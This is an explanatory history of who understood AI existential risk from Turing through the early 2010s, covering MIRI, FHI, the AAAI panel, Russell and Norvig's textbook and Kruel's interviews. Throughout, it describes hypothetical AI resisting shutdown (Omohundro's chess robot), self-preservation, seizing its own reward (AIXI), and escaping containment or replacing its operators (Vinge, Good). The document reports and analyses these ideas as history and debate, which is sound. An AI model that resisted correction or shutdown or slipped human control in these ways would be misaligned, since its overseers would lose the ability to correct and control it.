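# Who knew about AI existential risk in the early 2010s, and how the AI race formed

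## What AI existential risk meant, and what had been written by 2009

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control and causes human extinction, or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Mathematicians, philosophers and novelists had discussed it for decades before today's leading AI companies existed. DeepMind's founders started the company in London in 2010. OpenAI followed in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. All three now compete to build the kind of machine that the earlier warnings were about. It matters who already knew the argument that AI could end humanity when these companies formed, because people who went ahead despite knowing it may be judged differently from those who had never heard it.

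Several of the words that people now use for the subject were rare or missing at the time, so the terms come first.

### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase "existential risk", according to Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he used it for a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A future in which some people live on under permanent machine rule could therefore qualify, as well as extinction. Bostrom did not require that the danger be likely, or even physically real, so long as people at the time could not rule it out. A person can therefore call AI an existential risk and still expect things to go well. Bostrom's first man-made example was the first atomic bomb test, which some of the bomb's builders worried might ignite the atmosphere. This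 later turned out to be impossible.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do practically any intellectual task a human can. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that only a small minority of researchers were pursuing general AI directly, and that this minority typically called it AGI. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, they left the term out of their questions so that nobody would connect the survey with a particular group. Superintelligence means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every field.

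AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden et al. (2023) call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, institution or humanity as a whole. This definition doesn't specify whose values those should be, so a system could be well aligned with a dictator.

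### The core argument

In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot to explain the danger at the first conference on AGI. In the text he posted afterwards, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that even this harmless-looking machine would resist being turned off unless its designers took great care.

The argument starts with a system that is good at pursuing a goal. The system predicts the result of each action it could take and chooses the one that best serves the goal. Suppose the goal is to play as much good chess as possible.

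That goal leaves out nearly everything the robot's owners care about, including their safety, their electricity bill and their wish to stop playing. A human guest would consider these things without being told. The robot might also work out what its owners want, but nothing in its goal gives their wishes any weight, and making the robot more intelligent would not change that. Bostrom later used the name "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Burden et al. describe it as an answer to the hope that smarter machines would naturally acquire better aims.

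A robot whose goal is to play chess has reason to stay switched on, because it can't play while it is off. It also has reason to acquire more computing power, which would let it search more moves, and to stop anyone from rewriting its goal, because a robot with a different goal would play less chess. A machine built to prove theorems would have the same three reasons. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) concluded that almost all such systems would protect their "utility functions", the scores by which they rank outcomes, from modification.

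A weak robot with these incentives is a nuisance that people can switch off. People lose control when the machine is better than they are at planning, persuasion and designing technology, because it can then foresee and prevent attempts to stop it. The machine need not hate anyone to be dangerous. A paper from the Singularity Institute, an early organisation devoted to the problem, argued that the danger arises because a machine may have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive, and dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction.

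One possible fix is to reward the robot for letting people switch it off. Burden et al. summarise a proof by Nate Soares and colleagues that this is harder than it looks. Suppose the robot expects to earn 100 points from playing chess if it keeps running. It still resists shutdown if that earns 50 points, but if shutdown earns 200, it does something alarming to make its owners press the button. Tuning the reward so that the robot has no preference gives it a reason to gamble, because it can take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the result is poor.

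The argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, in which AI able to improve AI would set off very rapid gains in capability. An explosion would make the problem worse by leaving people little time to notice a mistake.

Critics have attacked the early steps of the argument. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside its search space, the set of possibilities its programmers defined. A program that chooses among chess moves cannot choose to guard its power supply, however much computing power it has. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but the objection has much less force against the systems the argument is about, whose options include actions in the world. Burden et al. question whether advanced AI would single-mindedly maximise a score. They point out that humans do not obviously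 behave this way, so general intelligence does not require it. In 2009 nobody could settle these questions by experiment, because no system came near the abilities the argument assumes.

### Four levels of awareness

To "know about" such an argument can mean four things, and evidence of one is easy to mistake for evidence of another.

- **Having heard of the idea.** Anyone who saw *The Terminator* in 1984 had met a computer that tries to exterminate humanity. The film gives no reason to expect this of a machine that someone built to play chess.
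- **Being able to state the argument.** This takes an explanation of why a machine without malice would resist its owners.
- **Accepting it.** A person who accepts the argument thinks the danger real enough to take seriously, though perhaps improbable or far off.
- **Acting on it.** Action means giving money, changing a career or altering a company's plans. It can pull in opposite directions: one person who accepts the argument refuses to build AGI, and another tries to build it before someone more careless does.

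These levels are not strictly ordered. Many people have a vague fear of AI that they could not defend, while others follow the reasoning but reject the conclusion. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining to friends why a chess robot should avoid being turned off. Omohundro had expected adult audiences to agree and start working on safe designs, but recordings of some of his older lectures show listeners standing up, red in the face, and screaming at him. Those listeners had heard the argument, so a list of people "aware" of AI risk would have to include them.

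### From Turing to Vinge

The idea is older than the computer. lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, begins with the English writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 expected machines to gain supremacy over the world and wanted every one of them destroyed. (lukeprog was the online name of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute.)

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, expected something similar in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine that thinks for them. He wrote, in a passage that lukeprog quotes, that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He gave the prospect only a few lines, and the essay was published after his death, so it is better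 evidence of Turing's own views than of what his colleagues knew.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached far more readers. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine can do only what people have put into it, citing a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. He argued that machines that learn and act faster than people may do their damage before anyone understands what they are doing. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles, and a military machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules that wins on points at the cost of national survival. He wrote that if people cannot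 interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to know beforehand that its goal is what they truly want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's article appeared in *Science*, one of the most widely read scientific journals, so a wide scientific audience could read about the problem of the badly specified goal by 1960. Wiener also worried that people would learn too late when to switch a machine off, but he did not suggest that the machine would try to stop them.

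The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, came closer to that. In 1959 he wrote that machines able to design better machines would bring either a utopia or "the extermination of the human race". In a 1965 paper he argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine, better than any human at every intellectual activity, would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to what he called an "intelligence explosion". In 1970 he considered the proposal that people simply stand ready to cut the power. He replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and then replace them with robots, so people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians. lukeprog quotes the 1959 and 1970 passages, which are less familiar.

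Good was one of the first people to state the danger, but he also wanted the machine built soon. His 1965 paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that writers who quote the paper usually leave out this sentence. They also tend to drop a condition from Good's prediction that the machine would be the last invention people need make, which was that it be docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good had changed his mind by 1998, when he wrote in a biographical note that he suspected "survival" should read "extinction". In the note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he also thought international competition would make a machine takeover impossible to prevent.

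A writer named Cade had already connected the danger with a race in 1966. He predicted that major nations would have to hand their decisions to intelligent machines or submit to nations that had already done so. lukeprog quotes the passage at length.

In 1972 Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. He published the results in 1973, and Müller and Bostrom reproduce them. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Only 1 percent of respondents expected computers with adult human intelligence in ten years, and 17 percent in twenty.

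Michie did not report how many people answered the takeover question, and a takeover need not mean extinction. The poll also does not show whether anyone could have explained how a takeover would happen. Even so, a large part of this small group thought the danger was more than negligible, some forty years before the companies of the deep-learning era hired their first researchers. Little action followed. Good had called in 1970 for an association to consider the problem, and had hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980, but nobody founded an organisation devoted to it until thirty years after his call.

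In the meantime the idea lived mostly in science fiction and among futurists. Vernor Vinge was both a science fiction novelist and a futurist, and taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed "the physical extinction of the human race" as one possible result. He did not believe that locking the machine up would work, and compared the machine to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards and eventually hits on some "helpful advice" that sets him free. He also distrusted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour the dangerous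 version. He expected competition to defeat legal bans too, since a ban would only ensure that someone else got the machines first.

### The first organisations and papers, 2000 to 2009

In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer who was then 20, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. It became the first organisation devoted to AI existential risk, but its original mission, according to Timelines Wiki, was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that benefits humanity. He expected the first self-improving AI to gain "nearly absolute physical power over our world", so he set out to build a benevolent one. The institute later turned from creating such a system to studying its dangers, though Burden et al. could not establish exactly when.

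Bostrom brought the subject into academic philosophy. In a 2002 paper, he ranked ways humanity could end suddenly, roughly in order of probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in, and just ahead of engineered disease. The one-paragraph entry describes a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. In 2003 Bostrom published a better-known version in which the machine makes paperclips, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a wide public.

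Few established scientists endorsed any of this. According to Burden et al., the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote a book about threats to civilisation himself, placed Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) presented superhuman AI as a triumph and gave 2045 as the date of the singularity, the point at which technological progress becomes too rapid to comprehend. A reader who followed the public discussion of superintelligence could therefore come away mainly hopeful.

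Two publications made the case more fully in 2008. Omohundro's paper explained in general terms why different goals lead to the same dangerous behaviour, and he presented it to people who wanted to build AGI. Yudkowsky contributed a chapter on AI to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection. The whole argument was therefore in print by 2009, though publication dates don't show how many people in AI had read it.

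### How "alignment" became the word

None of these authors called the problem "alignment". Wiener wrote about purposes, Good about motivation and Yudkowsky about Friendliness. As late as March 2012, the headings of lukeprog's timeline referred to "human-friendly goals", and the Singularity Institute described its subject as "AI risks". In 2023, Burden et al. told the same history under the heading of alignment, which makes the term look as old as the problem.

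As early as 2002, Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter of Stanford University used the word "alignment" in the title of a paper about artificial agents, *User-Agent Value Alignment*. They treated an agent much as economists treat an employee whose interests differ from the employer's. Their subject was incentives, and neither the title nor the problem they posed mentioned human extinction.

The term "alignment" took hold among people worried about existential risk around 2014. In November 2014, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, warned on the website Edge that a machine's utility function might not be perfectly aligned with human values. A month later, Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, used the word in the title of a research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence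 with Human Interests*. The institute's researchers issued a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in 2016.

Searching the emails, interviews and company papers of 2011 for "AI alignment" will therefore turn up almost nothing, even if the writers knew about the risk. The terms to look for are "Friendly AI", "risks from AI" and "the singularity".

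## The small groups working on AI risk, 2009 to 2013

In a May 2011 phone call with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn said he knew of between two and five research groups in the world that took AGI safety seriously. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) later released an edited transcript. The two groups with the fullest records are the Singularity Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford.

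### Staff and money

When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the Singularity Institute's staff in February 2011, they put its costs at about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, the highest salary they mentioned. The institute had received between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. By December it had seven staff and about $500,000 in the bank, according to its post *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011).

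The tax filings collected on ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page give the totals for each year:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 |

Donations to the Singularity Institute doubled between 2011 and 2013, from about $660,000 to $1.33 million. Its spending fell by nearly half in 2013, after it gave up two large activities. The institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that another organisation, Singularity University, had acquired its annual conference, and that a separate Center for Applied Rationality had taken over its work on teaching people to reason better. The newsletter described the previous twelve years as largely "movement-building", so the institute had spent much of its small budget on finding supporters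 before turning mainly to research. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in February 2013, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*.

FHI was also small. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalled that Bostrom had only three salaried researchers in the early years. The institute's main funder, the Oxford Martin School, provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than £200,000 a year, and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. Much of the early work had nothing to do with AI, because the researchers took grants on subjects such as the ethics of human enhancement to cover costs. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI kept growing and became *Superintelligence*. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

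Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. Its founders included Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator.

Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a web forum that grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that FHI had helped to start in 2006. Yudkowsky's series of essays on reasoning, the "Sequences", drew many readers to the forum. Karnofsky posted his long 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute only on LessWrong, because he believed everyone interested would see it there.

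### What they worked on

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute from late 2011, said in a Reddit question session that AIs are made of maths, so "we're basically a math research institute plus an advocacy group". Staff told Karnofsky that one of the main problems was how to build a machine that can keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal.

Suppose an AI will switch on an improved version of itself only after proving that whatever the new version does will be good. The new version will act on its own proofs, so the AI first has to prove that anything the new version proves is true. If both use the same mathematical rules, the AI has to prove that anything provable by its own rules is true. Löb's theorem, a result from the 1950s, rules this out. If a system of this kind can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could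 prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The AI would have to reject a successor that reasoned exactly as well as it did, or find another reason to trust it. Yudkowsky was working on this problem in 2011.

Other work looked for hidden faults in idealised agents. AIXI, a formula by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, describes a perfect reward-seeking agent with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, wrote that a specialist could read its equations and see that the agent would try to seize control of its own reward. The agent might also drop an anvil on its own head, because the formula treats it as separate from the world it acts on. He said that Hutter, after talking to the institute's staff, had come to agree that AIXI would kill its users. The institute also looked for decision theories,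 meaning rules for choosing between actions, that would not leave an AI open to blackmail.

Most machine-learning researchers would have found little in the institute's work that resembled their own. They trained programs on examples and measured how many mistakes the programs made on new ones. The institute's problems had no data, working program or score. The rational agent was a familiar idea in AI, and Burden et al. see the use of decision theory as part of a wider trend in the field. But a neural network learns its behaviour from data, and nobody writes down its goals in a form that a logician could check. When deep learning took off in 2012, the systems that drew the most attention looked even less like the agents in the institute's papers.

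The institute also had a reason not to produce work that would have impressed engineers. Karnofsky suggested that people with special insight into AI should be able to build something harmless and useful along the way, such as translation software. The staff replied that releasing knowledge generally useful for building AGI could be dangerous, since they wanted a friendly AI to come first.

### How the ideas travelled

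From 2006 the institute held the Singularity Summit, a public conference that brought together scientists, investors and futurists. The 2011 Summit raised over $300,000, a third of it from Tallinn and another third from ticket sales. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) lists Kurzweil, Vinge, Thiel, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google and co-author of the leading AI textbook, among the speakers confirmed for 2012. DeepMind's founders met Thiel, an early investor in their company, through a Summit.

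Speaking at a Summit did not mean accepting the institute's argument. Karnofsky told the staff that many impressive people were loosely connected with the institute but few endorsed its mission. From what he had seen of Thiel and Kurzweil on stage, he thought both disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to rely on openness and strong institutions for safety.

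The AGI conferences were smaller, but they reached people who were trying to build the technology. Google hosted the 2011 conference, and Yudkowsky planned to go, hoping to make contacts for a future team to build friendly AI. In January 2011 FHI held the first Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford, its first conference explicitly about AI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the new company DeepMind, gave a talk. According to Sandberg, an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated among attendees, more than three years before the book was published.

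Moshe Looks, who led AGI development at Google, spoke at the same conference. Tallinn recalled Looks telling AI developers that they should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". So by early 2011, leading AGI developers at both DeepMind and Google had been in direct contact with people making the argument. They were unusual, though, since Tallinn had found from talking to AI developers that they "aren't necessarily aware of these issues".

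In December 2012 the AGI conference took place in Oxford. FHI held a second meeting alongside it, on the effects of AGI, and Müller and Bostrom polled the participants.

A third route was effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. One of its founders, the philosopher Toby Ord, worked at FHI. In late 2011 Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute was working with the movement, which people then called "optimal philanthropy", and the institute expected the movement to direct substantial funds to existential risk within a few years.

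Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later, also heard the argument through this network. He joined the call between Karnofsky and Tallinn in May 2011. Tallinn, who put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei understood the case for caution, but he found the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened. He said there might be no bomb, or the steps people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He also thought that a company such as Google or Facebook might change people's ideas about intelligent systems within a few years. Tallinn doubted that the big companies would do this, except possibly Google, and said he would watch neuroscientists and AGI start-ups instead.

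### Karnofsky's critique

Although Karnofsky is known as a critic of the institute, he told it in February 2011 that he agreed unfriendly AI was an existential risk. On GiveWell's blog, he called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI's risks and benefits. He objected to the institute's plan and doubted its competence to carry it out.

In May 2012, Karnofsky set out his full case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), arguing that withholding money from the institute would probably serve its mission better than donating. He imagined that the institute had built an all-powerful AI with a "Friendly" goal and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof of its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, reasoning that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

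Karnofsky thought there was a safer way to build advanced AI. He defined an "agent" as software that works out which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out. A "tool" does the same calculation but only shows the result to a person. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, and it has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. Karnofsky argued that in nearly all existing software, programmers could separate the calculation from the action, and so could leave the action out. He complained that the institute assumed AGI would be an agent and hardly tried to explain why.

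Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power and outrun rival teams. He answered that anyone so reckless would not take the time to apply a theory of friendliness either, and that the remedy was security measures to stop such people. His answer leaves out the cautious developer who hurries because a reckless one might build an agent first, which is the more important case for an AI race.

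He also doubted the organisation. It had few achievements that outsiders would recognise, and its supporters seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its whole budget was $541,080.

Muehlhauser had read a draft of Karnofsky's post. He thought the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. In a comment under the post, he wrote that the institute was undergoing "comprehensive changes".

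Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools by saying that a machine that only gives advice still has to choose what to tell people, and that choice can go wrong. He borrowed an example from a LessWrong reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and kills himself, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. Asking the machine to explain its advice may not help, since a chess computer's reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions that nobody can read. Yudkowsky also denied that most software works like Google Maps, since factory robots and stock-trading programs act without waiting for approval. He concluded that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

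Tallinn had raised a simpler objection in his emails to Karnofsky the year before. He argued that anyone could turn a powerful tool into an agent by connecting it to a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer. Karnofsky replied that he was more worried about a person using the tool to take over the world. Later events supported Tallinn's point. Companies first offered language models that only wrote text, then connected them to software that let them act.

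### From critic to funder

By 2015 GiveWell's staff had asked senior computer scientists for good reasons not to prepare for the danger, and had attended a conference on the subject. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) called the arguments they had found against preparing "largely unconvincing". The staff still thought that tools might arrive before agents, as Karnofsky had argued, but they treated this as one of several uncertainties and favoured preparing anyway. Muehlhauser had by then left MIRI and was working for GiveWell as a research analyst. Amodei was advising GiveWell and suggested that one of the most serious and least studied risks was the effect of advanced AI on military rivalry between nations.

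MIRI and FHI each had a budget of about $1 million a year at that point. Large grants came from Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and which Karnofsky led. It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017. The next year, it and its partner Good Ventures promised up to £13.3 million, the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, according to Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). That was about ten times what the Martin School had provided between 2006 and 2012. Sandberg wrote that much of it went unspent because the faculty limited and then froze FHI's hiring.

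## What AI researchers thought of the risk, 2009 to 2013

Most AI researchers in these years had no connection with the Singularity Institute or FHI. Nobody asked a representative sample of them whether they had heard the argument that advanced AI could escape human control. The best evidence is an official panel, a textbook, a set of email interviews, a poll that most invited experts did not answer, and one researcher's memories of a deep-learning laboratory.

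### The official panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to consider, among other things, the prospect that computers would match human abilities or "surpass human intelligence in a variety of ways".

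AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members. They included Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, and Andrew Ng, who helped start Google's deep-learning project in 2011. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, on the California coast. The chairs chose the place partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering.

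One subgroup dealt with the fear of losing control. Horvitz and Selman's (2009) interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely, and to share the reasons for "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". Horvitz and Selman did not give those reasons. They came closest when they remarked that AI researchers found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing, whereas the biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden breakthrough.

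They attributed the fear to lay people, futurists and science-fiction authors. They named Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov, whose robot stories feature built-in laws of behaviour, and said the panel had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. They did not mention Omohundro, Yudkowsky or Bostrom, or the argument that a machine with a harmless goal would have a reason to resist being switched off. So a group of leading researchers had heard of the idea by early 2009 and most rejected it, but they may have rejected only the version they knew from Kurzweil and films. The panel also recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, which later became a large part of AI safety.

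At least one member disagreed with the conclusion. David McAllester, who headed a computer science institute in Chicago, discussed it with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. Fortnow (2009) reported in *The Singularity* that McAllester expected a computer to begin improving itself repeatedly, in what he called an "AI chain reaction". McAllester thought this could happen within a couple of decades and was certain to happen eventually. Fortnow thought it never would, because he believed that people think in ways computers can't. A LessWrong reader later asked McAllester why the panel felt reassured. He replied that many members had supported the wording, but that he would not dismiss a chain reaction in the next few decades and was trying his "very hardest to make it happen".

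McAllester therefore accepted one of the premises that worried Yudkowsky, but it made him want to build the machine. Horvitz too was less certain than his report suggests. He told a radio interviewer that he had "mixed feelings" about the singularity, although he compared the idea of a virtual receptionist taking over the world to a kite evolving into a 747.

In July 2009, six panel members presented the findings in an hour-long session at IJCAI, one of the field's largest conferences, according to its programme (IJCAI, 2009). Ten days later, the New York Times ran a front-page story, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), which opened with computer scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating limits on research. The headline was misleading, because the article reported that the scientists had generally discounted the idea of a highly centralised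 superintelligence. They worried more about lost jobs, robots that kill without human orders, and criminals who might use artificial voices to impersonate people. Mitchell said the meeting had made him want to speak out, but his example was the amount of data that companies collect about people's lives. Horvitz compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be carried up to heaven.

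The panel's final report had still not appeared three years later, when a book about the singularity reprinted Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012).

### The textbook

The standard AI textbook gave a much better account of the danger than the panel did. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* was in use at 1,200 universities, according to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), which quotes the textbook's passage on the danger at length. The third edition (2009) has a section on the ethics and risks of AI that covers six worries. Russell and Norvig gave one or two paragraphs each to the first five, which include unemployment and the misuse of AI, and three and a half pages to the sixth, under the heading "The Success of AI might mean the end of the human race".

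Russell and Norvig asked whether AI is more dangerous than ordinary software and found three possible sources of danger. A system may misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack. Its designers may also give it the wrong goal. A system told to minimise human suffering may work out that people always find ways to suffer and that the best solution is to have no people. Russell and Norvig thought the most serious danger was that a system that learns may turn into something its designers never intended, and they introduced it with Good's 1965 passage on the intelligence explosion.

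Russell and Norvig went on to discuss Yudkowsky's Friendly AI by name, reporting his view that designers should build in friendliness from the start while expecting to make mistakes, and that the machine will change as it learns. They explained that fixed values are inadequate because an extremely powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of its time would now be fighting to restore slavery. But a machine that can revise its values might observe that people think it moral to kill annoying insects because insect brains are primitive, and then apply the same reasoning to people.

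Russell and Norvig also cited Omohundro's example of a chess program and a similar one from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. Minsky had imagined a program that takes over all the Earth's resources to build bigger computers for solving a mathematical problem. They concluded that even a program meant only to play chess or prove theorems needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

Students who read these pages could have stated the argument, but nobody recorded how many read them. The passage is in chapter 26 of a 27-chapter book, and a course can easily end before reaching it. MIRI was also an interested party and was pleased to see its work get "such mainstream academic exposure". The passage is still strong evidence about Russell and Norvig themselves. Norvig was a research director at Google, and Russell went on to organise a panel on the effects of AI at the 2013 IJCAI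 conference. The AAAI report looks odd in comparison, because the field's main professional body and its main textbook dealt with the same subject in the same year, but only the textbook mentioned the people who had worked on it most.

### Kruel's interviews

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who posted as XiXiDu, began emailing researchers, telling them he wanted to "estimate the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI". He continued until 2013, according to *XiXiDu’s AI Risk Interview Series*. Kruel's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 people who answered. Most of them worked on AI, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The others included the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

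Kruel asked when machines would reach roughly human level, and how likely such a machine was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years. He also asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, and how important it was to work on safety first. In the early rounds, he asked how aware people were of the risks compared with how aware they ought to be.

Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founding researchers of AI, said in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* that there was an even chance that by 2050 machines would do about 80 percent of human jobs as well as people, and a 90 percent chance by 2100. He put the chance that such a machine would become superhuman within five years at 90 percent, but the chance of extinction during this century at only 0.01 percent. His figures imply about an 80 percent chance of superhuman machines by around 2100,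 and about one chance in 8,000 that such machines, if built, would wipe people out. His low estimate of extinction therefore didn't depend on the machines being far away. He still called LessWrong's goals "extremely important" and wanted work on safety to start at once and grow as AGI came closer.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, thought the reader's pot plant was more likely to take over the world than an AI, and that the only danger came from AI so stupid that it killed people by accident. Donald Loveland, a retired specialist in automated theorem proving, answered "ultimately 95%" when Kruel asked about extinction. He meant that artificial minds would eventually replace humans, perhaps by slow evolution, but he thought people were safe from an AI takeover this century. Kevin Korb of Monash University in Australia called research on the risks "the key issue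 in the ethics of AI" and said that AI research might have to stop if nobody could make a good case for continuing. But he did not believe any project was close to success.

These researchers agreed on little except timing. Korb, Loveland and Bentley all thought that any danger was a long way off. David Plaisted, a computer science professor in North Carolina, told Kruel that he had long wondered about such questions and was surprised that people weren't more concerned. He wasn't worried himself, because the problems of AI still seemed so difficult.

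### How many of them already knew the argument

Kruel asked his respondents about awareness in general, not whether they had heard the argument before he wrote to them. From their answers, one LessWrong reader noticed that only Nilsson, of the four researchers in the second round, seemed to know Omohundro's argument. Nilsson had recommended one of Omohundro's articles to Kruel.

Four of the ten people in a later round also showed signs of knowing it, or something close to it. Eray Ozkural referred to "Omohundro drives". Richard Loosemore criticised the Singularity Institute and FHI by name. Monica Anderson had published an article on unfriendly AI in 2010, and Laurent Orseau had written a paper on self-modification and mortality in artificial agents. All four were trying to build general AI of some kind. That makes about five people out of fourteen, and of the five, only Nilsson was from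 the mainstream of the field.

Some of the others were plainly answering a different argument. Bentley said that an AI was extremely unlikely to become "self aware" and take over the world as in the movies. Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher who answered in the first round, saw no reason to expect a machine to have any "emotional stance" towards people, or any lust for power. But in Omohundro's example, a chess robot would resist being switched off even though it had neither. Peter Gacs, a specialist in the theory of computation, supposed that the questions came from Kurzweil's books, which he hadn't read.

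A researcher who doesn't mention an argument may still know it. Nilsson called his own answers "maybe hasty", and busy people answering a stranger's email have little reason to show what they have read.

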